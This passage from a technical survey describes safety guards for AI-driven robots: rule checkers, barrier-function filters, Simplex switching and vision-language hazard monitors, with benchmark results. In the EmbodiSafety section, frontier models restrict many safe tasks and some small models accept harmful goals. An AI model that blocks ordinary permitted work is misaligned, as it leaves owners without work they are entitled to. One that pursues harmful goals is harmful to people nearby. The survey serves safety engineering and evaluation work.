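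Precondition checks also handle the order of actions well, because an engineer can store the robot's history as a fact in the state. For example, releasing the pressure in a pressure cooker adds the fact "pressure released", which is a precondition for opening the cooker. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes a standard planning program that broke a rule about which of two stacking moves had to come first. A real robot arm caused a collision when it carried out a sequence with the same mistake, while a reordered plan finished the task safely.

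Preconditions are harder to write for hazards that depend on time. A robot that leaves a burner on and goes to tidy the living room violates no precondition, unless the engineer adds "burner off" to every action that takes the robot out of the kitchen. That would also forbid a harmless ten-second trip. For such hazards, engineers need rules about the whole trace or a forecast of what the robot will do next.

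### The safety chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard of this kind for language-model robots. A person writes rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, an expert checks the formulas, and a program combines them into one automaton. Whenever the planner proposes an action, the guard works out which symbols the action would change and whether that would put the automaton in a violating state. If so, the guard removes the action, and a language model adds an explanation of the violation to the planner's prompt.

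In one example, the planner has to reach the toilet and proposes walking to the bathroom. The chip blocks this because a rule requires the robot to enter the living room before the bathroom. The planner then proposes the living room, but the chip blocks that too because the robot must enter the bedroom first. With both explanations in its prompt, the planner finds the permitted route.

The chip also checks whether the rules allow the task to end. A rule such as "close the fridge if you have opened it" sets no deadline, so a monitor alone could not enforce it. But this planner has to signal when it is done, and the chip can reject that signal while the fridge is open.

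Yang and colleagues tested the chip on household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator, with up to five rules per task.

| Planner | Runs without a violation | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% |

The next test used up to ten rules on a real Spot, a four-legged robot. The chip prevented every violation, while the planner with the rules in its prompt avoided violations in 34% of runs. Both setups completed 98% of tasks. A separate program checked physical preconditions, such as whether the robot was near the mail it was about to pick up.

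As with SafeTap, the perfect scores are unsurprising, because Yang and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the chip enforced. The chip did not reduce the number of completed tasks once experts had checked the formulas, and this result is more informative.

The comparison with rules in the prompt is out of date. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 planning problems with a safety constraint in the prompt, and only one of the 123 executable plans violated it. But each problem had only one constraint, and most of the models' other plans failed because they violated ordinary preconditions.

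### AgentSpec

Many rules don't need the full power of LTL. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The metal rule would look like this:

- Trigger: the robot is about to switch on the microwave.
- Check: there is metal inside.
- Enforcement: stop.

Instead of stopping the robot, a rule can ask the user, run a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider.

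One of their rules prevents damage from pouring. When the planned action is "pour", the rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and blocks the action if it isn't. The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the robot may water a plant but can't pour water on a laptop. Because the list contains what is allowed, the rule also protects objects that nobody thought of. The metal rule has the opposite default and allows the action when the world model contains no metal. The drawback of a list of allowed targets is that it also blocks some safe actions, such as filling a new vase that isn't on the list.

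Wang and colleagues tested the rules on SafeAgentBench, a set of hazardous household tasks with safe counterparts. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and the pouring rule covered 96 of them. The checks took about a millisecond.

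These are good results for so few rules, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's risks. The experiment therefore shows that a short list can cover known hazards, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the household tasks. The rules had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which would normally mean that about 4% of the stops were unjustified and 29% of the hazardous cases got through. However, the paper also describes the 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, so the true miss rate is unclear. One rule did not block putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Another banned all pouring, including watering plants.

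### ProbGuard

AgentSpec, which later studies use as a baseline, intervenes when the next action would break a rule. That may be too late if a burner has been left on. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, instead estimates from past traces how likely the robot is to stay safe. In its example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

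The method describes each moment by true-or-false symbols for whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. A program counts how often the robot moved from each combination to each other one in 30 traces per task. It adds one to every possible move's count so that moves absent from the traces don't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

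Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, its next move is to switch the stove off in 80% of cases and to leave in 20%. Once it has left, it returns in time in 70% of cases and exceeds the limit in 30%. Let k be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and a the probability when the robot is away, and count switching off as a safe end. Then

k = 0.8 + 0.2a and a = 0.7k,

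which gives k ≈ 0.93 and a ≈ 0.65. With a threshold of 0.9, the guard does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen and steps in as soon as it leaves.

A probabilistic shield uses the lowest risk the robot could still achieve, whereas ProbGuard uses the risk that follows from the robot's usual behavior. ProbGuard can therefore intervene even when a safe course of action is still available. It also needs new traces if the planner's behavior changes.

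In the household experiments, the guard either stopped the robot or added a warning to the planner's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the planner | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strict threshold, stopping prevented most unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. The robot finished only one task in ten, which few owners would accept. Warnings preserved most of the robot's usefulness but left one run in seven unsafe, since the planner could ignore them or choose another unsafe action. Dantas and colleagues describe a similar problem with software agents that handle transactions. In one study, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely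 and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

The probabilities are rough because Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun used only 30 traces per model. They would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 per model to be 95% confident that an estimate was within ten percentage points of the true value. Even that many would not correct a poor choice of symbols. If the robot returns quickly from the porch but slowly from the cellar, a model that records only "away from the kitchen" gives both trips the same risk.

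## Safety filters for robot motion

The preconditions of an action usually leave out how the robot will move. For example, a robot handing someone a cup might be allowed to start once it is holding the cup and the person is within reach, whether its arm will move at 0.2 or 2 meters per second. At the higher speed, the arm has a hundred times as much kinetic energy. The preconditions also don't limit how hard the gripper pushes if it meets the person's face instead of their hand.

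A safety filter checks every motion command, often dozens of times a second or more, and adjusts any command that would take the robot out of a set of safe physical states.

### Safe sets and control barrier functions

Engineers define the safe set with a function h of the state x, which here contains the positions and speeds of the robot and the things around it. They choose h so that it is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is then

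C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

The filter has to make C forward invariant, which means that a robot that starts in C stays in C at all later times.

Suppose the robot drives straight toward a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is the distance between them, h = d − 0.5. Checking that h is still positive isn't enough, because a fast robot at 0.51 m will cross the boundary before the next check. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall. It allows a command u only if

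ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h under that command and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the robot always obeys the inequality, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command satisfies the inequality.

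In the example, h falls at the robot's speed u, so the inequality becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and not at all at 0.5 m.

Many commands usually satisfy the inequality. The filter picks the one closest to the command u₀ that the robot's controller proposed:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

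If u₀ satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the controller proposes 1 m/s at a distance of 1 m, which violates the inequality, the filter sends 0.5 m/s instead. For an arm with seven joints, u is a list of seven joint speeds, and the solution may steer the hand around an obstacle instead of slowing it down. A computer can solve this small problem in about a millisecond.

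If the person walks toward the robot at speed w, their motion also reduces h, and the inequality becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.5) − w. At w = 1 m/s, the robot must stand still at 1.5 m and back away if the person comes closer. With a wall behind it, the robot may have no command that satisfies the inequality, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

### Reachability analysis and Simplex

The example assumed that the robot reaches any commanded speed at once, but a heavy robot needs time to brake. Moving at v = 1 m/s and braking at a = 2 m/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 m to stop. To stay 0.5 m from a person standing still, it must therefore start braking at least 0.75 m away. If it is still moving toward the person at 1 m/s when it is 0.7 m away, it hasn't broken the 0.5 m limit, but no command can prevent it from doing so.

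Reachability analysis finds such states. As Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, explain, an engineer first specifies a failure set, here every state with d below 0.5 m. A program then computes the unsafe set, the continuous counterpart of a shield's lost states, by solving the equation

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

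where ℓ(s) is the current safety margin, here d − 0.5, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the braking robot, V = d − v²/(2a) − 0.5, which is −0.05 m at a distance of 0.7 m. The solution also gives the safest action in each state, which here is full braking.

Exact solutions are practical only for simple robots. A grid with just ten values for each angle and speed of a seven-joint arm would have 10¹⁴ cells.

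A guard can switch controllers based on V. The usual controller drives the robot while V is safely above zero, and the guard applies the brakes before V reaches zero. This is an example of Simplex, an arrangement that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines an unverified controller that performs the task well with a simpler, verified controller that keeps the system safe. A switch transfers control while the verified controller can still prevent a failure. The engineer has to verify only the switch and the simpler controller, so the other controller can be a neural network of any size. A Simplex guard brakes hard at the last moment, whereas a barrier filter slows the robot gradually, which is better if the robot is carrying something that could spill.

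### Braking distance and slow verdicts

Now suppose the person walks toward the robot at speed w, and the guard takes a time τ to reach a verdict. For the robot to stop with 0.5 m to spare, the guard must begin its check when the distance is at least

v²/(2a) + w·v/a + (v + w)τ + 0.5 m.

The terms are the robot's braking distance, the distance the person walks while the robot brakes, the distance both cover during the delay, and the margin.

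| Delay before the verdict | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 m | 1.25 m |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.95 m | 1.65 m |
| 2 seconds | 2.75 m | 5.25 m |

Many kitchens are shorter than 5.25 m. Slowing the robot helps only partly, because the person still covers 2 m during a two-second delay. Even at 0.1 m/s, the robot would need about 2.75 m.

Real delays vary widely. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran a filter on a laptop alongside a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns images and an instruction directly into motor commands. A vision-language model (VLM) took about 1.15 seconds to name the hazard in a scene, which would require a distance of 3.55 m in the example. The barrier calculation took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases, which adds less than half a centimeter to the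 required distance.

A slow model therefore cannot be the last defense against collisions, however good its judgment. It can still judge things that don't change within seconds, such as whether to hand someone a knife.

### Protective stops on industrial robots

Factories use much the same calculation to keep workers away from moving robots. The relevant standard, ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025), covers both industrial robots and their installation. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the 2025 edition includes requirements for robots that share space with workers, previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066.

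One method in that specification is to monitor the distance between worker and robot and trigger a protective stop if that distance becomes too small. The required distance is the sum of how far the worker walks before the robot stops, how far the robot travels before it starts braking, its braking distance, and allowances for sensor errors and for a worker's reach into the monitored area. Unless the system measures the worker's speed, the engineer must assume 1.6 m/s. At that speed, with a 0.2-second delay before braking and 0.5 m for the allowances, the example robot would need about 2.07 m of separation.

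A protective stop is automatic, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers. The robot keeps its place in its program so that it can resume later. Engineers distinguish three categories of stop:

- **Category 0:** the robot cuts power to its motors immediately.
- **Category 1:** the robot brakes under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2:** the robot brakes and keeps its motors powered, while a safety function checks that it stays still.

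A handover requires the person to reach the robot, so keeping a distance doesn't work. The specification limits the force and pressure that contact can put on each part of the person's body.

Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that the new edition also sorts robots into classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and adds cybersecurity requirements. These requirements do not bind the maker of a kitchen robot, because ISO excludes service robots and household products from the part of the standard on robots. The American standards body ANSI notes that the safety principles can still be useful for other robots.

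### Filters around vision-language-action policies

A VLA policy usually produces no written plan, so a precondition check has nothing to examine. The policy outputs a short batch of motor commands, which the robot carries out before the policy takes in new images. A safety filter can check each command during that interval.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe their barrier filter as the first for a vision-language-action policy. A vision-language model (VLM) names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector and depth cameras locate it, and a program encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter keeps this ellipsoid from touching a second one around the gripper. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the VLM picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so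 it also holds for learned policies.

In simulation, the robot still collided with an obstacle in 31% of runs. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to errors in identifying and locating objects, and some to parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. It maps the occupied space from depth data, then solves Poisson's equation in the free space, with the value fixed at zero on every obstacle's surface. The solution is smooth and positive throughout the free space, so it can serve as h. Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks a hazard as it moves.

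| Filter (simulated tests) | Runs with a collision, without → with filter | Completed tasks | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests counted collisions differently. Agarwal, for example, counted any movement of the hazard by more than a millimeter as a collision. But Wilkinson and colleagues also tested Hu and colleagues' filter themselves, and it had 27% collisions and 54.4% safe completions. Wilkinson and colleagues' whole-arm filter cut collisions to a third of that level but did not complete more tasks safely. Often the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the policy, which doesn't plan far ahead,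 failed to find another way.

A filter also has to identify which object the robot is supposed to touch, or it will keep the gripper away from the bowl the robot should pick up. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer the target from the policy's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input. Their filter then removes that object from its list of obstacles.

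Agarwal's proof covers only a stationary hazard with exactly known geometry, and he treats the results with moving hazards only as empirical. When a hazard moved 30 cm during the run, collisions fell from 46% to 30% with a filter that assumed it had stayed in place, and to 22% with one that tracked it. The hazards moved at 5 cm/s, a twentieth of the walking speed in the braking example, so the results are little evidence of how the filter would perform around people. On a real arm, the filter reduced the number of runs in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 to 3 out of 16.

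If no command satisfies all its constraints, Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command. A verified fallback, as in Simplex, would be safer, although braking is not always the right fallback.

### Constraints from a language model

A collision filter treats a robot carrying a cup of water the same as one carrying a dry sponge. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to add constraints that depend on what the robot is holding. For each object in the scene, the model judges whether the held object may be above, under or around it, and whether the robot should be cautious near it. The model also judges whether the robot may tilt the held object.

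If the robot is carrying water near a laptop, a program extends the laptop's shape upward beyond the robot's reach. The resulting column becomes a forbidden region with its own barrier function, h. For extra caution, the program tightens the limit on how fast h may fall, so the arm approaches the boundary more slowly.

In one test, people steered a real robot arm holding a cup of water near a laptop and books. The arm violated a constraint 59% of the time without a filter, 42% with a filter for collisions alone, and 0% with the full filter. In a kitchen, the full filter stopped a learned policy from putting a metal cup in a microwave. A motion filter can thus enforce a rule against microwaving metal if a language model supplies the rule.

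The mathematics still guarantees that the arm stays out of the forbidden column if the map and the model of the robot are accurate, but it does not guarantee that the language model chose the right regions. Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o on more than 50 known constraints. When they asked about one possible constraint at a time, it found 99% of the known constraints, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were not among them. Many of those extra constraints would probably block safe actions. They had also adjusted the prompt until the model did well enough on their test data, so it might do worse in an unfamiliar home.

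The filter doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright, either. Brunke and colleagues penalized tilting in the optimization instead of forbidding it, because forbidding it could have left the robot with no allowed command.

### Safe sets learned from images

Some failures are hard to describe as a region in space. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of spilling, where engineers may lack both a formula for the failure and a model of how the material moves. Nakamura and colleagues instead learn both from camera images, in a method they call a latent safety filter. They tested it on a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles:

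1. They recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 with spills, and trained a network to predict how a compressed description of the images changes after each action.
2. They labeled images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to recognize one. Its output replaces the margin ℓ.
3. They used reinforcement learning on the predicted outcomes to approximate V and a policy that avoids spills.
4. During a run, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and hands control to the safety policy if V would fall too low.

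With a poorly trained task policy, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and three of those four lost a single sweet. It didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colors, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer than the bags in its training data.

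Once the dynamics are learned, the proof no longer applies to the real robot. Even a perfect solution for V would show only that the robot avoids failure according to its learned predictions, and Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal guarantee. An engineer could restore a guarantee by showing that the predicted ḣ is never wrong by more than ε and having the filter require ḣ ≥ −αh + ε, which would make it somewhat more cautious. Such a bound may be realistic for an arm's joints but is much harder to obtain for a bag of sweets.

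The method also requires new training for each new constraint. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, address this by letting the user specify a failure with an image while the robot is in use. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, instead use a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". When a simulated arm had to move a block using only camera images and its own joint readings, their filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46%, but task completion fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed dropped from 62% to 6%. Learned filters therefore seem better suited to supplementing a geometric collision filter than to replacing it.

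## Hazard recognition by vision-language models

The rules, maps and safe sets described so far all require someone to specify a hazard, even if only with a sentence or an image. An engineer can instead ask a VLM whether anything about an action is dangerous, so nobody has to think of the hazard in advance. The answer comes without a proof, however, so the engineer has to test how often the model is right.

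### Four forms of model judgment

| Form | What it examines | When it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that refuses | the command, often with an image or description of the scene | before the robot moves |
| Separate reviewer | one command or planned step, often with a camera image | before that step, usually after a second or more |
| Video monitor | recent camera frames | during the movement, often some seconds late |
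| Detector on internal signals | numbers inside the policy that produces the motor commands | at every control step, within about a millisecond |

Having the planner refuse unsafe instructions requires no extra component, but if the model overlooks a hazard while planning, the same model has to notice it while judging the plan. A separate reviewer doesn't have to make the plan and only judges whether it is safe. Researchers have tried GPT-4o and Gemini as reviewers of commands. Planners and reviewers judge planned actions, so they can't react when a pot starts to slip from the gripper, but a model monitoring video can if it responds fast enough.

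Early planners seldom refused unsafe tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a set of household tasks later used to test AgentSpec, found that a better language model improved planning but had little effect on safety awareness. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a refusal rate of only 10% for SafeAgentBench's explicit hazards. *SafeMind* reports a later run with GPT-4o in which one planner refused 37.0% of the unsafe tasks described in detail and 13.3% of those phrased abstractly. It carried out about a third of each kind and failed at the rest without refusing. These figures are out of date, because the best current models almost never agree to a plainly harmful goal.

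### EmbodiSafety

EmbodiSafety (Cui et al., November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current models. It has 1,632 tasks, of which 1,092 show a single image and 540 show a sequence of two to eight frames. The model receives an instruction with the images and chooses one of six responses.

| Response | Correct when |
|---|---|
| Proceed | the task is safe as it stands |
| Refuse | the goal itself is harmful |
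| Clarify | the robot first needs missing information |
| Constrain | the goal is acceptable but requires precautions |
| Recover (sequences only) | something has gone wrong, without lasting harm, and the robot can fix it |
| Escalate (sequences only) | a person has to take over |

"Clarify" and "escalate" are both deferrals. Most earlier benchmarks allowed only accepting or refusing, which leaves no correct answer for a task like handing someone a knife.

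A model's answer must pass three levels. Suppose the robot is about to hand over a knife with the blade toward the recipient. At level one, the model must choose "constrain". At level two, it must also identify the exposed blade as the danger. At level three, it must give a workable next step and at least half of the precautions in the reference answer. GPT-5 grades levels two and three. Its grades matched those of human experts on about 93% of a sample of answers, and replacing it with other graders changed the scores of five models by at most 1.5 percentage points.

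In the table, each cell gives the result for single images and then for sequences.

| Model | All three levels right | Harmful goals accepted | Needed safeguards omitted | Safe tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 3.4% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 0.4% / 1.3% | 6.5% / 7.0% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% / 7.8% | 25.2% / 25.3% | 66.1% / 37.0% | 1.5% / 35.1% |
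| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% / 9.6% | 24.8% / 83.5% | 51.1% / 88.3% | 26.1% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% / 13.1% | 18.0% / 13.9% | 64.7% / 23.2% | 1.9% / 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with safety training | 52.2% / 27.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 7.0% / 0.0% | 17.4% / 71.9% |

A model omits a needed safeguard when it answers "proceed" to a task that calls for a refusal, a question, a precaution or human involvement. The rate of these omissions corresponds roughly to a guard's miss rate, and the share of safe tasks the model restricts corresponds roughly to a guard's false-block rate. On images, the two leading models each omit about 5% of needed safeguards and restrict about 40% of safe tasks, close to the rates of the imaginary guard in the lunch example, so most of their restrictions would be needless if hazards were rare.

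Claude Opus 5.5's approval of a task is much more informative than its objection. The model restricts 95.4% of the image tasks that need a safeguard and 49.2% of the safe ones, so a restriction multiplies the odds of a hazard by only 0.954/0.492, or about 1.9, while an approval divides them by about 11. If the chance of a hazard is initially 1%, it rises to about 2% after a restriction and falls to about 0.1% after an approval.

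The false-block figures may look worse than they would be in a kitchen. The benchmark counts every response except "proceed" to a safe task as a restriction, including an unnecessary "move slowly", which inconveniences the owner far less than a refusal. Most of the images also come with several instructions, so a safe task often takes place in a scene where another task would be dangerous. The sequences include only 57 safe tasks, and Claude restricted 24 of them (42.1%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 55%. Three new experts labeled a sample without seeing the reference answers, and their majority agreed with the "proceed" label in at least 95% of cases, so bad labels do not explain the figures.

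The zeros for harmful goals slightly overstate performance. The benchmark counts a harmful goal as accepted only if the model answers "proceed". In sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 gave an answer other than "refuse" to about a fifth of the harmful goals. If that answer was "constrain", the robot would pursue the harmful goal with precautions, but the benchmark would not count it as accepted.

Models can also recognize a danger and still respond to it poorly. Among the sequences that needed precautions, when GPT-6 Astra identified the risk and chose the right response, it still proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of cases, compared with 20.2% for Claude. Claude also handed over to a person 22.2% of the failures that the robot could have recovered from itself.

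MiMo-Embodied and RoboBrain are built for robots, and at 7 billion parameters they might be small enough to run on board, but in their present form they are unusable as guards. RoboBrain2.0-7B told the robot to proceed with 83.5% of the harmful goals in sequences. MiMo-Embodied scored 35.8% on images, but this overstates its ability to recognize hazards, because 24% of the image tasks are safe and the model approves nearly all of those. It also approves two-thirds of the tasks that need a safeguard.

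Training on 40,000 examples improved the small Qwen model's performance on images, where it then omitted 7.0% of the needed safeguards and restricted 17.4% of safe tasks. That is arguably a better balance for a guard than Claude's. On sequences, however, the trained model restricted 71.9% of safe tasks and handed over more than half of the failures from which the robot could have recovered. The comparison also somewhat favors Qwen because its training examples used the same six responses as the test, whereas Claude had them only in its prompt.

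All the scenes are generated video, because staging thousands of accidents would be dangerous and expensive. Cui and colleagues had people check the annotations, but nobody has yet shown that a model's error rates on videos of generated kitchens carry over to real kitchens.

### Warnings from video

A still image of a robot holding a kettle may not show a danger that develops two seconds later. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could spot such dangers in 438 videos of household robots acting unsafely. They made the videos with a video generator and a physics simulator, drawing partly on American hospital records of household injuries.

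Annotators marked four moments in each video: when the robot visibly starts toward the danger, the last chance to intervene, the point of no return 200 milliseconds later, and the impact. A warning gets full marks only if it comes between the first two.

| Model | Warned before any visible sign | Warned in time | Warned late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% |
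| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

Claude Opus 4.1 detected 93.6% of the hazards if an alarm at any time counts as a detection, but in two-thirds of the videos it raised the alarm before any hazard was visible. Every video in the set contains a hazard, so a program that always raised the alarm at the first frame would score 100% on this measure. Without safe videos, the benchmark can't provide a false-block rate, although the premature alarms suggest that it would be high. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

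Pu and colleagues' own monitor, HD-Guard, uses a small, fast model to label each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once. A yellow label sends the recent frames to a larger model that reasons about them while the small one continues labeling new frames. HD-Guard takes 3.10 seconds on average to respond, half as long as a large model they compared it with, but still too slow to prevent collisions. In the braking example, where a person and a robot approach each other at 1 m/s each, a guard with that delay would have to begin its check when they are about 7.5 m apart.

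Vision-language models have recognized hazards less well in real recordings than in generated ones. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of three mobile robots driving among people and obstacles. They labeled each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mainly by distance. A frame was unsafe if there was contact, or if a person or obstacle was closer than a threshold of 0.35 to 0.6 m, depending on the robot. The models classified the frames using 2 to 32 frames of history, with or without readings from the robot's motion and distance sensors.

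Qwen2.5-VL had the best accuracy, 73.4%. Always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%, the share of safe frames. No model recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames as unsafe in any of the 96 configurations. The prompt may explain part of that failure, since it described an unsafe state as "extreme proximity" without giving a distance, and a model could reasonably put 0.5 m in the milder class.

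Farooq and colleagues therefore also checked whether a model had answered "potentially unsafe" before each of the 86 unsafe events. They counted a warning as timely if it left enough time to react and brake, but no more than five seconds beyond that.

| Model and input | In time | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
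| Qwen, 6 frames and sensor readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 frames and sensor readings | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL with six frames gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but it classified only 54.3% of all frames correctly, so much of that coverage probably comes from warning often. At most 22% of the events got a timely warning. Late warnings left too little time to stop the robot before the unsafe event. The robot could respond to a very early warning by slowing down, but if it slowed down at every such warning, it would be moving slowly much of the time.

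### Confidence and calibration

A guard could make better use of an unreliable model by taking the model's confidence into account. It might block the action when the model reports a hazard with high confidence and refer the decision to a person when confidence is low. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

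Farooq and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. A program sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence and compares, for each bin B, the share of correct predictions with the average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 verdicts. For 800 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 90% are correct. For the other 200, its average confidence is 70% and 60% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

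Qwen had the best calibration of the three models overall and InternVL the worst. Qwen's confidence was also somewhat higher when it was right, with a correlation of about 0.3 between confidence and correctness. With camera images alone, InternVL's correlation was negative, reaching −0.52 with long histories. In that setting it tended to be more confident when it was wrong, so a guard that referred only low-confidence cases to a person would have referred the wrong ones. InternVL also gave the most timely warnings, so choosing among these three models means giving up either some timeliness or a trustworthy measure of confidence.

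Good average calibration is not enough for a guard, because hazards are rare. If 1% of actions are hazardous, a model that answers "safe, 99% confident" to every question has a calibration error of zero and misses every hazard.

The guard must estimate low probabilities accurately. Suppose an owner considers a kitchen fire 200 times as bad as a needless interruption. The guard should then block an action whenever the probability of a fire exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. To apply that threshold, it must distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, and a score averaged over all predictions provides almost no information about whether a model can do that.

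### Detectors inside the robot's policy

A vision-language-action policy produces many internal numbers as it turns images into motor commands. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to compute a failure score for each step from these numbers.

The training data consisted of recorded runs, each labeled only as a success or failure, with no record of when a run went wrong. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. Within a failed run, it also pushes the average score after the sharpest rise above the average before it. This teaches the network roughly when the failure began.

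Conformal prediction, a method that derives limits from held-out examples, sets the detector's alarm thresholds. The detector scores a set of successful runs, and a program chooses thresholds so that at most a share α of new successful runs will trigger an alarm. This guarantee holds if the new runs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it limits false alarms but not misses. In the main tests α was between 15% and 25%, so the guarantee alone would allow the detector to interrupt as many as one successful run in four.

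In simulation, the detector took 0.001 seconds per step, while a monitor based on an 8-billion-parameter VLM took 2.343 seconds. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful runs, was 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for the VLM. The comparison is slightly unfair to the VLM because a run counted as a failure if the VLM flagged any frame, which tends to produce false alarms. On a real robot arm, the detector reached 91.4% and 97.2% on two sets of tasks that were not in its training data.

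This is fast enough to stop an arm that is about to drop a dish. However, the detector recognizes task failure rather than danger. A robot that smoothly puts a bowl containing a fork in the microwave and turns it on has succeeded at its task, and its internal signals would probably look like those of any other success. To catch this kind of hazard, the detector would need runs labeled as dangerous.

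### The argument for model judgment

The argument for using a VLM as a guard assumes that the model has broad knowledge of hazards, applies it to cases nobody listed, and can see the relevant facts. If all three assumptions are true, the model should catch many of the hazards that a specification omits.

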